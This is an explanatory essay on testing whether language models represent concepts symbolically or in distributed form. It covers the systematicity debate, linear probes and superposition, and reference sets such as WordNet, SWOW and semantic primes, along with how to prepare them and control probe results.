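# Testing whether language models hold symbolic or distributed concepts, using fixed reference sets

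## What "symbolic" and "distributed" mean for a language model's concepts

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It stores whatever it has learned about dogs, Tuesdays or the past tense in long lists of numbers, and no number has a label such as "dog". Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether such lists can amount to symbols, which are discrete and combine by rule, or only to distributed patterns, which come in degrees and spread over many numbers.

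One way to test whether a language model's concepts are symbolic or distributed is to compare the numbers inside the model with a reference set, which is a list of concepts, often with relations between them, that people fixed before anyone looked inside the model. One example is WordNet, a database that groups English words by shared sense and links each sense to more general ones. We can learn little from such a comparison until we define "symbolic" and "distributed" for a list of numbers, and researchers use each word for several properties.

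### Tokens, layers and vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A series of layers then recomputes each token's vector using information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation vector, and each position in it is a unit. Because the layers use earlier tokens, "bank" has different activation vectors after "river" and after "savings", although it starts with the same vector in both cases.

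The last activation vector has to yield a prediction. For this the model stores an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary, and that vector stays the same whatever the text. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the probability that token y follows text x is

Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the activation vector at the end of the network, γ(y) is the unembedding vector of y, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose λ(x) is (2, 1) after "The cat", and the vocabulary has only two tokens, "meows" with (1, 1) and "barks" with (1, −1). The scores are 3 and 1, their exponentials about 20.1 and 2.7, and "meows" gets 88% of the probability.

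An experimenter can look for a concept in activation vectors, which vary with context and layer, or in unembedding vectors, which do not. A finding about one may not hold for the other.

### Three questions inside one phrase

A concept is local if one unit represents it, and distributed if a pattern over many units does. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, illustrate this with six symbols. In the local version, each symbol has its own position in the vector, so "mouse" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). In the distributed version, three numbers count vowels, consonants and non-letters, so "mouse" is (3, 2, 0) and "a" is (1, 0, 0). This code is shorter and puts similar strings near each other. However, sharing units can make different symbols indistinguishable, as with the opening and closing brackets, which both become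 (0, 0, 1).

Whether a concept counts as local or distributed depends on the reference set, the list of concepts one starts with. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English. Its output has one unit per phonetic feature (front, tensed, nasal and so on), each with the value 1 or 0, and the vowel of "we" is a pattern across these units. The output is therefore local if the reference set consists of phonetic features, but distributed if it consists of speech sounds.

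A concept can also be discrete, meaning either present or absent, or graded, meaning it comes in degrees. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) gives examples of both in language. English verbs take a past tense and prepositions do not, so "followed" exists and "befored" does not, whereas no firm rule settles when to write "fast" and when "swift". A network that computes with continuous numbers can still produce nearly discrete outputs, because many networks contain functions such as the sigmoid. This S-shaped curve gives in-between outputs for inputs near zero, and outputs close to 1 or 0 for large positive or negative inputs, respectively. The next-token formula behaves the same way. With two candidate tokens, the probability of one is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores, so the answer can flip while the vector changes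 smoothly, and we can learn little about the vector from the flip alone.

Concepts can also differ in how they combine. They combine by rule if a fixed procedure builds the whole from its parts and their arrangement and leaves the parts recoverable, and they are mixed if the whole records only which parts went in. Adding up Ferrone and Zanzotto's local vectors for "a cat catches a mouse" gives (1, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0), meaning one "mouse", one "cat", two of "a" and one "catches". "A mouse catches a cat" gives the same sum, so the sum doesn't record who caught whom, even though the code is local and fully discrete.

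### A code with two units

The reverse case, a distributed code that is discrete and combines by rule, needs only two units. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) discusses a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Here a can stand for Ann, b for Bill and R for "sees". To encode these sentences, we can represent Ann as +1, Bill as −1, the subject position as the vector (1, 1) and the object position as (1, −1). We then multiply each position's vector by the number for the name that fills it, and add the two results.

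| Sentence | Calculation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann sees Ann | (1, 1) + (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| Ann sees Bill | (1, 1) − (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Bill sees Ann | −(1, 1) + (1, −1) | 0 | −2 |
| Bill sees Bill | −(1, 1) − (1, −1) | −2 | 0 |

Neither unit alone identifies the subject. Unit 1 is 0 both when Ann sees Bill and when Bill sees Ann, and unit 2 is 0 both when Ann sees herself and when Bill sees himself. But half the sum of the two units gives the subject, and half their difference gives the object. Only four points in the plane occur, so the names are discrete. The encoding also follows a rule, since subtracting (2, 2) changes the subject from Ann to Bill, whoever the object is.

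Small changes to the code can break these properties separately. If the names may take any value between −1 and +1, the code becomes graded but still follows the rule. If subject and object share the vector (1, 1), then "Ann sees Bill" and "Bill sees Ann" both become (0, 0), and the code is only a mixture. If the entries for "Ann sees Ann" and "Ann sees Bill" are swapped, all four sentences still have different vectors, but changing the subject from Ann to Bill now adds (0, −4) with one object and (−4, 0) with the other, so the code has become a lookup table. An experimenter who checked only that the sentence can be recovered from the vector would miss this last change.

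### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known case for symbols in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units. Whether a concept is coded locally, in a single unit, or distributed across many was mostly irrelevant to their case. They started from the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", which they called systematicity.

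The pairing is expected if both sentences consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. It would be a coincidence if each sentence were a single unstructured item, since someone who learns a language from a phrase book can easily know one line and not the next. They argued that the same is true of thoughts, so thoughts have parts too. By this argument, a network whose states have no such parts is the wrong description of the mind, although it might describe the hardware that runs a symbol system.

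Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished being spread over many units from having constituents, which are parts that themselves stand for something. Connectionists could point out that distributed states have parts, but this does not show that they have constituents. Analysing "cup" into features such as "has a handle" does not show this either, because the features only help define "cup". Similarly, "is an unmarried man" defines "is a bachelor" but is not part of that expression.

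They also considered features with the role built in, such as "John as agent" and "Mary as patient". These work for one clause but not for two, because the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient} fits both "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Finer features would separate the two sentences, but this would require roughly as many basic features as there are sentences. The objection matters for work with reference sets because a flat list of concepts, however long, can show which concepts are present in a vector but not whether they are constituents of anything.

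Smolensky replied that vectors can have constituents. His tensor product representation multiplies a vector for each filler (an element, such as "Ann") with a vector for its role (the position it occupies, such as subject) and adds up the products. The two-unit code above is a small example. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky pointed out that the fillers can be recovered exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. He held that discrete structures are embedded in a continuous system and that symbolic rules only approximate what that system does. He did not accept that his representation reduces the network to hardware for a symbol system.

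Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the constituents of such a sum are not actually present when the sum is, and so cannot cause anything (summarised in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, 2026). In the two-unit code, for example, "Ann sees Bill" is (0, 2), and the subject vector (1, 1) does not appear in it. Tim van Gelder had a more permissive standard, under which it is enough that reliable processes can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole. For a trained model, the disagreement becomes partly empirical, because researchers can check whether later layers respond to the recoverable subject or to something else.

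The argument also has a weakness on the symbolic side. Kenneth Aizawa objected that a system can build complex symbols from parts and still lack systematicity, a point that *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes up. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can design a symbol system that allows aRb and forbids bRa. They reply that the prohibition needs an extra clause in the grammar, whereas a network can have such a gap without any added mechanism.

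Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that modern networks have not met the challenge. Their test case is a 2023 study in *Nature* by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a large family of miniature artificial languages. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the model struggled with rules only slightly outside its training data and behaved unsystematically on many problems within it. This result counts against the training method but does not measure how large language models perform.

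Their more general point, that even perfect behaviour would leave systematicity unexplained, is harder to answer. A lookup table with all four sentences would behave perfectly, but nothing about a lookup table requires it to have all four. Comparing vectors with a reference set can address the narrower question of whether a particular model has reusable parts, but not why a kind of mind must be systematic.

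### Fodor's conditions as tests

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned Fodor's (1998) five philosophical conditions for concepts into four tests that a network can pass or fail. Fodor's conditions are that concepts act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, are constituents of thoughts and of one another, are often learned, and are shared between people. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning as uncontroversial, merged application to the world with sharing, and split constituency into two tests.

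The tests covered five image networks. The pictures fell into 18 classes with invented names such as "dax", and each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge styles. The tests used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a label from activation vectors, to read concepts from the networks.

- Grounding: the class label should follow the defining visual features when the rest of the picture stays fixed. The networks scored about 98%. When 99% of each class's training pictures shared a colour, pretrained networks still reached 75% on pictures where colour was no guide, against 5.6% by chance.
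- Type: a detector for "vertical" trained on ovals should also work on rectangles. After training on a single class per value, detectors reached around 75% on unseen classes, and they did better after training on 15 of the 18.
- Modularity: deleting the layout from a vector should leave shape and edge style readable. The networks largely passed.
- Causality: deleting the layout should reduce the classifier that names the picture to guessing about layout. Every network failed, and accuracy on the deleted concept stayed far above chance.

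It is odd for a concept to pass the modularity test but fail the causality test. After the deletion, the probe could no longer find the layout, but the classifier that named the picture still could, so it must have been using some other trace of the layout. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may store "oval and horizontal" as its own symbol, in addition to "oval" and "horizontal". The deletion method may also explain the result, since the reported results come from removing only the most prominent direction for each concept, and removing more damaged every concept. A layer-by-layer follow-up was inconclusive.

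It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The composite concepts were also plain conjunctions, in which order makes no difference, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a network distinguishes subject from object. The lasting lesson is that finding a concept with a probe does not show that the network uses it.

### Boleda's middle position

Boleda (2025) argues that language models represent grammar in a near-symbolic way and word meaning in a distributed way, because training on language pushes them toward the form that suits each. She calls a small sub-unit of the network near-symbolic if it is causally involved in encoding or processing a single linguistic construct. Her main evidence is individual neurons and attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that have grammatical functions.

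This definition mostly concerns the first of the three questions, together with causal use. A small sub-unit could meet it even with graded values, and the definition doesn't require concepts to combine by rule. A code like the one for Ann and Bill would fail it if spread over every unit of a large model, even though its constituents could be recovered. Boleda acknowledges that she groups several properties under "symbolic" and that her definition is fuzzy. Her thesis may be right about where concepts are easy to localise, but that would do little to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question.

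She has since grown doubtful herself. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, a seminar talk with the same title as the paper, Boleda (2026) reported that several models have a few units with extreme values on most inputs, and that these units favour frequent words such as "the". This mechanism is near-symbolic, but it tracks word frequency. She said that unfinished work on how much of a network each prediction needs had found little near-symbolic processing, and that early signs for the split between grammar and meaning were "not looking great". She also noted that researchers usually start from a textbook category and search the model for it, so they can miss discrete mechanisms that no textbook lists. This can happen in any experiment that uses a reference set.

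### Concepts as directions, and superposition

Most current experiments start from a more modest assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, under which a network represents concepts as directions in the space of activation vectors. In the classic example, which uses word vectors, the vector that leads from "man" to "woman" also leads roughly from "king" to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the phrase. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts are directions, from a weak one, in which some are.

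The strong version is false, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample was not one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Lee and colleagues' remedy is to fix a model, a layer, a concept and a body of data before saying anything. The concept is then linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

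E[ ℓ(W h + b, y) ] ≤ ε

where h is the activation vector, y the correct label, ℓ a penalty for errors, E the average over the data and ε the error one is prepared to tolerate. Whether the model uses the concept is a further claim, which needs an intervention: editing the activation vector to see whether the output changes as predicted.

The choice of concept can decide the result. Lee and colleagues recount experiments on a model trained on records of Othello games, in which linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy for black and white stones but 99% for "mine" and "yours". An experimenter whose reference set contained only the colours might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

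Even a clear positive result establishes less than people often assume. A direction usually runs across many units, which makes the concept distributed, but a direction along a single unit would make it local. The concept may be discrete or graded, since a vector can lie anywhere along the direction. The hypothesis also doesn't adequately explain how concepts combine. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) writes it as a plain sum of concept vectors, so the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum.

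A space with d units has only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language has far more concepts than that. Networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues called superposition. Suppose three concepts have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one concept is active, its own direction gives a reading of 1 and the other two give −0.5, so the concepts are easy to tell apart. If two are active, their readings fall to 0.5, and if all three are active, the vectors cancel. Superposition therefore works when few concepts are active at once. Concepts interfere less in large spaces, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64.

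Because of superposition, one component commonly responds to several unrelated concepts. Boleda cites a hand-annotated study of GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which around 90% of attention heads did so. Finding such a component is not evidence for or against the concepts being discrete or combining by rule.

### What each answer predicts

The three questions call for different measurements, and each predicted result has at least one other possible cause.

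| If the concept is… | An experimenter should see… | The same result can also come from… |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One unit separates examples from non-examples about as well as a probe on all units, and changing that unit alone changes the output | A unit that also serves concepts missing from the reference set |
| Distributed | No single unit comes close to the full probe, and removing any one unit costs little | Several local copies that back each other up |
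| Discrete | Positions along the direction form separate clusters, and borderline cases fall into one or the other | Test items that include only clear cases |
| Graded | Positions spread out continuously, with typical members further along than marginal ones | Noise, or an average over several senses of a word |
| Combined by rule | A probe trained on some combinations works on new ones, and the same edit has the same effect in every context | New combinations that closely resemble the training ones |
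| Merely mixed | The vector shows which concepts occur but not which fills which role | A badly chosen layer, or roles that the model divides up differently |

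## Choosing the fixed set of concepts

Before testing whether a language model's concept of "bird" is local or distributed, an experimenter has to decide that "bird" is a concept, and usually also that it belongs under "animal". The reference set records these decisions. Linguists, philosophers and psychologists have compiled several such sets, mostly for purposes unrelated to language models. Experimenters can use each one to detect some kinds of structure but not others.

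One small example is a tree of seven nouns that Nava and Wyart (2026) took from WordNet in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. "Organism" is at the top, with "plant" and "animal" below it. "Flower" and "tree" are under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are under "animal".

### WordNet and DOLCE

WordNet began at Princeton University in 1985. Its groups of words, called synsets, are based on experts' intuitions. It has 117,659 synsets and 155,287 words, according to *The polysemy of the words that children learn over time* (2016). Every noun synset links to its hypernym, the more general concept, and these links lead up to a single root, "entity". Individual people, countries and other places are at the bottom (*Prompt Engineering*, 2025). Other links connect wholes with their parts, members and substances. Verbs have further relations such as entailment,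 which links snoring to sleeping.

WordNet has no articles or prepositions, so an experimenter who relies on it tests only content words and misses much of the grammar. Boleda expects the meanings of content words to be distributed and the coding of grammar to be near-symbolic.

WordNet's noun hierarchy is weakest at the top. Its founder, George Miller, doubted that people could agree on words for the most abstract concepts, since these carry so little meaning (quoted in *Roget's Thesaurus as a Lexical Resource for Natural Language Processing*, 2012). In *Sweetening WORDNET with DOLCE* (2003), Gangemi, Guarino and colleagues objected that people were using WordNet as an ontology, a formal account of what kinds of things exist, although its makers had intended something very different. They discussed faults in the noun hierarchy and proposed to repair its upper levels with the ontology DOLCE.

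DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, is a foundational ontology, a set of very general, logically defined categories meant to hold in every domain. Its makers linked these categories to WordNet's upper noun synsets, and later work extended the alignment to more nouns and to verbs. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, used the extended alignment to label words in sentences. For example, they labelled "ventricle", in a sentence about the heart, as a Biological-Object, "car" as a Non-Agentive-Functional-Object and "trusted" as a Cognitive-Event.

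The tool that assigns these labels uses a fixed mapping and gives an empty label to any word outside it. DOLCE is also too coarse for many questions. All seven words in the organism tree would most naturally count as biological objects, so these labels don't distinguish a bird from a fish.

### Primes, norms, names and basic vocabulary

According to the theory of semantic primes, people build all their concepts from a few that nobody can define in simpler terms. Wierzbicka (2021), in *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later*, traces the idea to Leibniz. She proposed 14 primes in 1972. She, Cliff Goddard and other linguists then tested candidates against more and more languages, and by 2014 they had expanded the list to 65. She considers this list complete.

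A prime must have an expression in every language, so a single language without one can refute it. NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Semantic primes* summarises a 1987 thesis in which Deborah Hill tested candidate primes with native speakers of 15 languages. "Good" and "bad" passed, while "right" and "true" failed. The most contested prime today is HAVE PARTS. The linguists Nash and Wilkins hold that in Warlpiri, an Australian language, the verb used for a body and its parts expresses possession. Wierzbicka replies that a body can't own its head and arms, so the verb must mean "have parts" in such sentences.

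Primes are awkward to look up in a model because each prime is only one meaning of a word. The English words for them, such as "have" and "good", are common and have other meanings, so the vector for the token "have" covers more than the prime. None of the seven organism words is a prime. The primes are useful for testing whether a concept like "bird" has simpler concepts as parts, which requires different experiments from those on hierarchies.

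Norms come from large numbers of ordinary speakers instead of experts. *Comparative Probing of Lexical Semantics Theories for Cognitive Plausibility and Technological Usefulness* (Branco, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) describes two collections of norms. For the first, Binder and colleagues (2016) had over 1,700 people rate how strongly words relate to 65 attributes, which are unrelated to the 65 primes. The second, Small World of Words (SWOW), contains the responses of 83,863 people who saw cue words and named three associated words for each.

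A WordNet link is either present or absent, so a penguin is as much a bird in WordNet as a robin is. A test for graded concepts therefore also needs ratings, which, like association counts, come in degrees.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) uses hierarchies of names, such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. Sakata and colleagues had GPT-5 propose people and organisations, and kept those that exist in Wikidata, a public knowledge base. They did not start from Wikidata because some of its category names exist mainly for taxonomic convenience and are rare in ordinary use. Their places come from a list of country codes with United Nations regions and from an earlier geographic dataset. Each place is part of the next in its hierarchy, not a kind of it.

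The Swadesh list (1952) contains basic concepts such as body parts, kin and natural phenomena. Languages rarely borrow words for these concepts and are slow to replace them. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) used 101 of the concepts in 135 languages. The standard 100-word version includes "bird", "fish" and "tree" but not "organism", "plant" or "animal", so it is better suited to comparing one concept across languages than to testing hierarchy.

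| Set | Makers and theory | Size | Relations | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Experts at Princeton; words grouped by shared sense | 117,659 synsets | Is-a, part, member, substance; entailment for verbs | Grammar words, attributes, degrees of membership |
| DOLCE | Ontologists; categories based on philosophical principles | A small set of general categories | Logical definitions | Distinctions within a category, words without a mapping |
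| Semantic primes | Wierzbicka, Goddard and other linguists; indefinable concepts common to all languages | 65 primes | A grammar for combining primes | Most everyday nouns |
| Binder ratings | Over 1,700 raters; meaning as a profile of experience | 65 attributes | A graded score for each word and attribute | Is-a links |
| SWOW | 83,863 participants; meaning as association | 12,217 cue words | Strength of association | The kind of relation between two words |
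| Names | Sakata and colleagues; existing classifications | 224 people, 235 organisations and 27,971 places at the lowest level | Is-a or part-of, with one parent each | Ordinary words, entities with several parents |
| Swadesh list | Swadesh; vocabulary that resists borrowing | About 100 concepts | None | Hierarchy, specialised concepts |

### Turning the set into test items

Experimenters have to prepare any of these sets before use, and each step removes concepts or changes the relations between them.

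The first step is to settle on one sense per word. *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (2025) lists five noun senses of "horse" in WordNet: the animal, a piece of gymnastic equipment, the chess knight, the sawhorse and cavalry. A model has only one unembedding vector for the token "horse", so an experimenter studying these vectors can do little except drop such words. Nava and Wyart kept only words with a single sense among their candidates. This helps only partly, because "plant" passed the filter even though it surely also refers to power plants in the model's training data.

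With activation vectors, a sentence can show which sense of a word is meant. *What Does My QA Model Know?* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2019) used WordNet's own example sentences, such as one about cashing a check at the bank. Only about 33,000 synsets have an example, so Jullien and colleagues took their sentences from the Brown corpus, which contains about a million words of English.

Words that the model splits into several tokens have no single vector, so Nava and Wyart left them out. Sakata and colleagues wanted to include names like "Babe Ruth", so they used the activation vector of the last token for the more specific concept and the average over all tokens for its parent concept. Mathewson averaged over all tokens for every concept.

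Leaving out words with several tokens also biases the set toward common words, which are more likely to be single tokens. A difference in token count can be mistaken for a difference between concepts. In a translation model, Mathewson found that nouns from the Swadesh list had more similar vectors across languages than other concrete nouns, such as "hammer" and "basket". Mathewson attributes this to the Swadesh nouns being shorter, with 1.73 tokens on average against 2.21, rather than to their naming basic concepts.

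Many analyses need a tree, but WordNet allows a word to have several parents. "Dog", for example, is under both "canine" and "domestic animal". Nava and Wyart keep the parent that puts the word furthest from the root, which here is "canine". They then remove the words that failed the earlier filters and reconnect the remaining words.

Leaving out intermediate words changes the distances between the words that remain. In WordNet, "chordate" and "vertebrate" lie between "animal" and "bird", and "fish" is under "aquatic vertebrate", which is under "vertebrate". "Bird" is therefore three links from "animal" and three from "fish". In the seven-word tree, it is one link from "animal" and two from "fish". If the experimenter plans to compare distances between vectors with distances in the set, leaving words out changes the correct answer. Nava and Wyart checked that words further apart co-occur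 less often in both versions. But their main tests used only subtrees in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two children, so the results may not carry over to WordNet's irregular branches.

Word frequency is a problem because general and specific words are not equally common. People usually call a Granny Smith an apple, not a fruit or a Granny Smith, and psychologists call this middle level the basic level. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019) describes a method that predicts which WordNet synsets are at this level, partly from word frequency. In the organism tree, "bird" and "fish" are much more common than "organism". A probe that appears to detect how general a concept is may only be detecting how rare its word is. The experimenter can match words across classes for frequency and number of tokens, or at least report how well these two measures alone predict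 the label.

The classes should also be similar in size. Jullien and colleagues used 460 samples for each of six DOLCE categories, so guessing is right about 17% of the time. In the hierarchy of places, a random guess is right 20% of the time among five continents but 0.4% among 263 countries and territories. Scores for different levels are comparable only after correcting for chance.

Finally, the experimenter has to decide what to hold out for testing. If they hold out single items at random, a probe whose training set includes Tokyo can classify Osaka correctly because the two are similar. Sakata and colleagues instead held out whole branches, training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. In the organism tree, this would mean training on plants and testing on animals.

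This test is harder, and it also changes what is being tested. A probe that has learned only the labels "flower" and "tree" cannot answer "bird". Sakata and colleagues had this problem with a standard classifier, so they had to train it on some of the test data. Only a method that learns the relation between a concept and its parent can pass without such training.

### When the set is at fault

Suppose a model's vectors for "oak" and "daisy" are closer to each other than either is to the vector for "pine". This is an error according to the organism tree, which puts oaks and pines under trees and daisies under flowers. But it is correct in botanical classification, where oaks and daisies are flowering plants and pines are conifers. A poor match can therefore result from a problem with the model or with the reference set, since a comparison always tests both together.

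Studies have arranged the same organism concepts in different trees. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts using WordNet's hierarchy. Sakata and colleagues reused the organism concepts from that study but rearranged them by Linnaean rank.

One way to find faults in a reference set is to give people the same task as the models. Richardson and Sabharwal turned WordNet's links and definitions into multiple-choice questions and found that the best models scored 2–10 points below a conservative estimate of human performance. If people also reject an answer that WordNet counts as correct, a model's "error" on that item is weak evidence about the model.

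A more common precaution is to test only knowledge that the model has. Sakata and colleagues first asked each model to choose the parent of every item in a multiple-choice test, and kept only the items it got right. This is reasonable, but it also removes the items on which the model and the set disagree, so it can hide the problem. For the smallest model, the filter cut the number of research topics at the lowest level from 4,464 to 1,302. A good match on the remaining items doesn't show that the model organises the whole field as the set does, so the experimenter should report how many items the filter removed and from which branches.

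The best reply to the objection is to use several sets that rest on different theories. If a model matches SWOW but not WordNet, it has some organised knowledge of words but doesn't organise them the way WordNet does. Branco and colleagues made a similar comparison using brain scans instead of a language model. They converted WordNet and SWOW into vectors and used these to predict the brain activity of nine people who saw 60 nouns with pictures. The best WordNet vectors reached 72.8% accuracy, the best SWOW vectors 81.2%, and vectors learned from text 82.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

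This ranking is less certain than it looks. SWOW scored anywhere from 54.2% to 81.2% depending on how Branco and colleagues converted it into vectors, a much larger gap than the one between the two sets. With one conversion method, WordNet's score rose from 62.7% to 72.5% when they used 120,000 of its words instead of 60,000. Experimenters comparing sets should therefore try several conversions of each, or choose one before seeing any results.

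The sets also need to be independent. DOLCE and WordNet rest on different theories, but the DOLCE labels in these experiments are mapped from WordNet synsets, so a wrong WordNet sense produces a wrong DOLCE label. WordNet and SWOW make a better pair because WordNet comes from experts and SWOW from ordinary speakers' associations. Adding more sets does not resolve Boleda's worry about mechanisms that no textbook lists.

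### Labels written by a language model

Human labels are expensive, and researchers increasingly have a language model write them. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* used GPT-4o because WordNet does not list the attributes of each concept. GPT-4o wrote the attributes for five domains, including animals and plants, and labeled which concepts have which attributes. The first test was whether the resulting table could be recovered from language models' vectors.

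A good result in such a test is hard to interpret, because GPT-4o and the tested models learned from similar text and probably share many mistakes. Suppose GPT-4o marks every bird as able to fly, and the tested model also associates all birds with flying. The tested model is then scored as correct on penguins. This agreement shows that two language models are alike, which is a weaker finding than that a model's concepts match a human inventory. The study's second test is less prone to this problem, because its target order comes from WordNet's is-a links.

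A milder version of this concern applies to the people and organisations that Sakata and colleagues used. They confirmed in Wikidata that the entities exist, but GPT-5 proposed the candidates, and a language model is likely to suggest names that other language models have also learned a lot about. Models may therefore look better informed on this set than they would on a random sample from Wikidata.

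If machine-written labels are the only option, people can label a random sample independently, and the experimenter can report how often they agree with the machine. The items on which they disagree are the most useful, because if the tested model matches the machine's labels on most of them, the original match was partly due to tendencies the model and the machine share.

Human-made sets also carry some risk. WordNet, for example, is free to download, so a model may have read parts of it during training. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting ratings after the model's training data ends and keeping them private until the test.

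## Training a probe and controlling for what it learns by itself

The usual first experiment with a reference set is to train a probe to predict the set's labels from activation vectors. If a probe trained on some animals and tools can also distinguish animals from tools it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain some information about these categories. But part of a probe's score can come from memorised words or from cues in the test sentences, so most of the effort goes into determining what produced a high score.

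### From a word list to a score

Suppose the reference set has 300 nouns, 50 from each of six WordNet categories (animals, plants, foods, tools, vehicles and buildings), and the model's activation vectors have 4,096 units.

The experimenter first places each noun in several sentences, say 20. A sentence that names the category reveals the answer, so *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) tested nouns like "robin" in Wikipedia sentences that did not contain "bird". The informative words also have to come before the noun, because most current language models use only earlier tokens as context. In these models, "bank" has exactly the same vector in "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank was muddy".

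The experimenter next chooses which layer to probe, and no single depth is best. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) cites measurements on BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 in which the best layer for separating word senses differed between model families. The experimenter can compare every layer on a validation set, which is data kept aside for such choices, and report the test score of the chosen layer only. Choosing the layer by its test score would inflate the result.

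If a noun has several tokens, the experimenter pools their vectors, usually by averaging. Some studies also join the vectors of several layers end to end. The longer vector gives the probe more information, but also makes it easier for the probe to memorise the training words.

The data then have to be split into training and test sets by concept, so that all 20 sentences about owls are in the same set. If the split is by sentence, the probe can learn from 15 sentences that "owl" is an animal and repeat that answer for the other five. Unembedding vectors have a similar problem. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a WordNet probe on these vectors whose split could separate "dog" from "Dog", and a repeat of the experiment that kept such variants together.

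The standard probe is a logistic classifier. For a yes-or-no category such as "animal", it computes the score w · h + b from the activation vector h and turns it into a probability with a sigmoid. Training looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖²

where p(yᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of the i-th vector. The second term penalises large weights, and the experimenter sets its strength α on the validation set. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula for probes on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo models. With six categories, the probe computes one score per category and chooses the highest.

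Guessing would be right 17% of the time here. If the test set has 90 nouns, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Adding more sentences for each noun hardly reduces this margin, because 20 sentences about owls are not 20 independent tests of the category "animal".

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe on long vectors can fit nearly any labels, even arbitrary ones. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many labelings a linear classifier can fit, and Orhan (2014) gives a short derivation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

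Let C(p, N) be the number of ways to label p points with two classes so that a flat boundary through the origin of an N-dimensional space separates the classes. Now add one more point. If some boundary that separates the old points also passes through the new one, a tiny shift can put the new point on either side, so this labelling of the old points gives rise to two labellings. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the first case applies to C(p, N − 1) labellings, and

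C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

Applying this repeatedly, down to a single point, gives a sum of binomial coefficients:

C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

The constant b lets the boundary lie away from the origin, which has the same effect as adding one dimension, so N = d + 1 for vectors with d units. In a plane, N is 3. A straight line can separate all 8 labellings of three points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot separate give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. For six points, the formula gives 32 of 64 labellings, or half.

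A linear probe on d units can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 points and half the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) calls the second number the capacity. For 4,096 units, the two numbers are 4,097 and 8,194.

If each of the 300 nouns has one vector, they are far below both limits. There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to label them "animal" or "not animal", about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and each labelling has a linear probe that fits it perfectly. Perfect accuracy on the training nouns is therefore no evidence of a category. It doesn't determine the label of a new noun either, because 301 points are still below both limits, so two probes that fit all 300 nouns perfectly can disagree about the new one. Using all 20 sentences per noun doesn't help much, since by the formula nearly every labelling of the resulting 6,000 points is separable.

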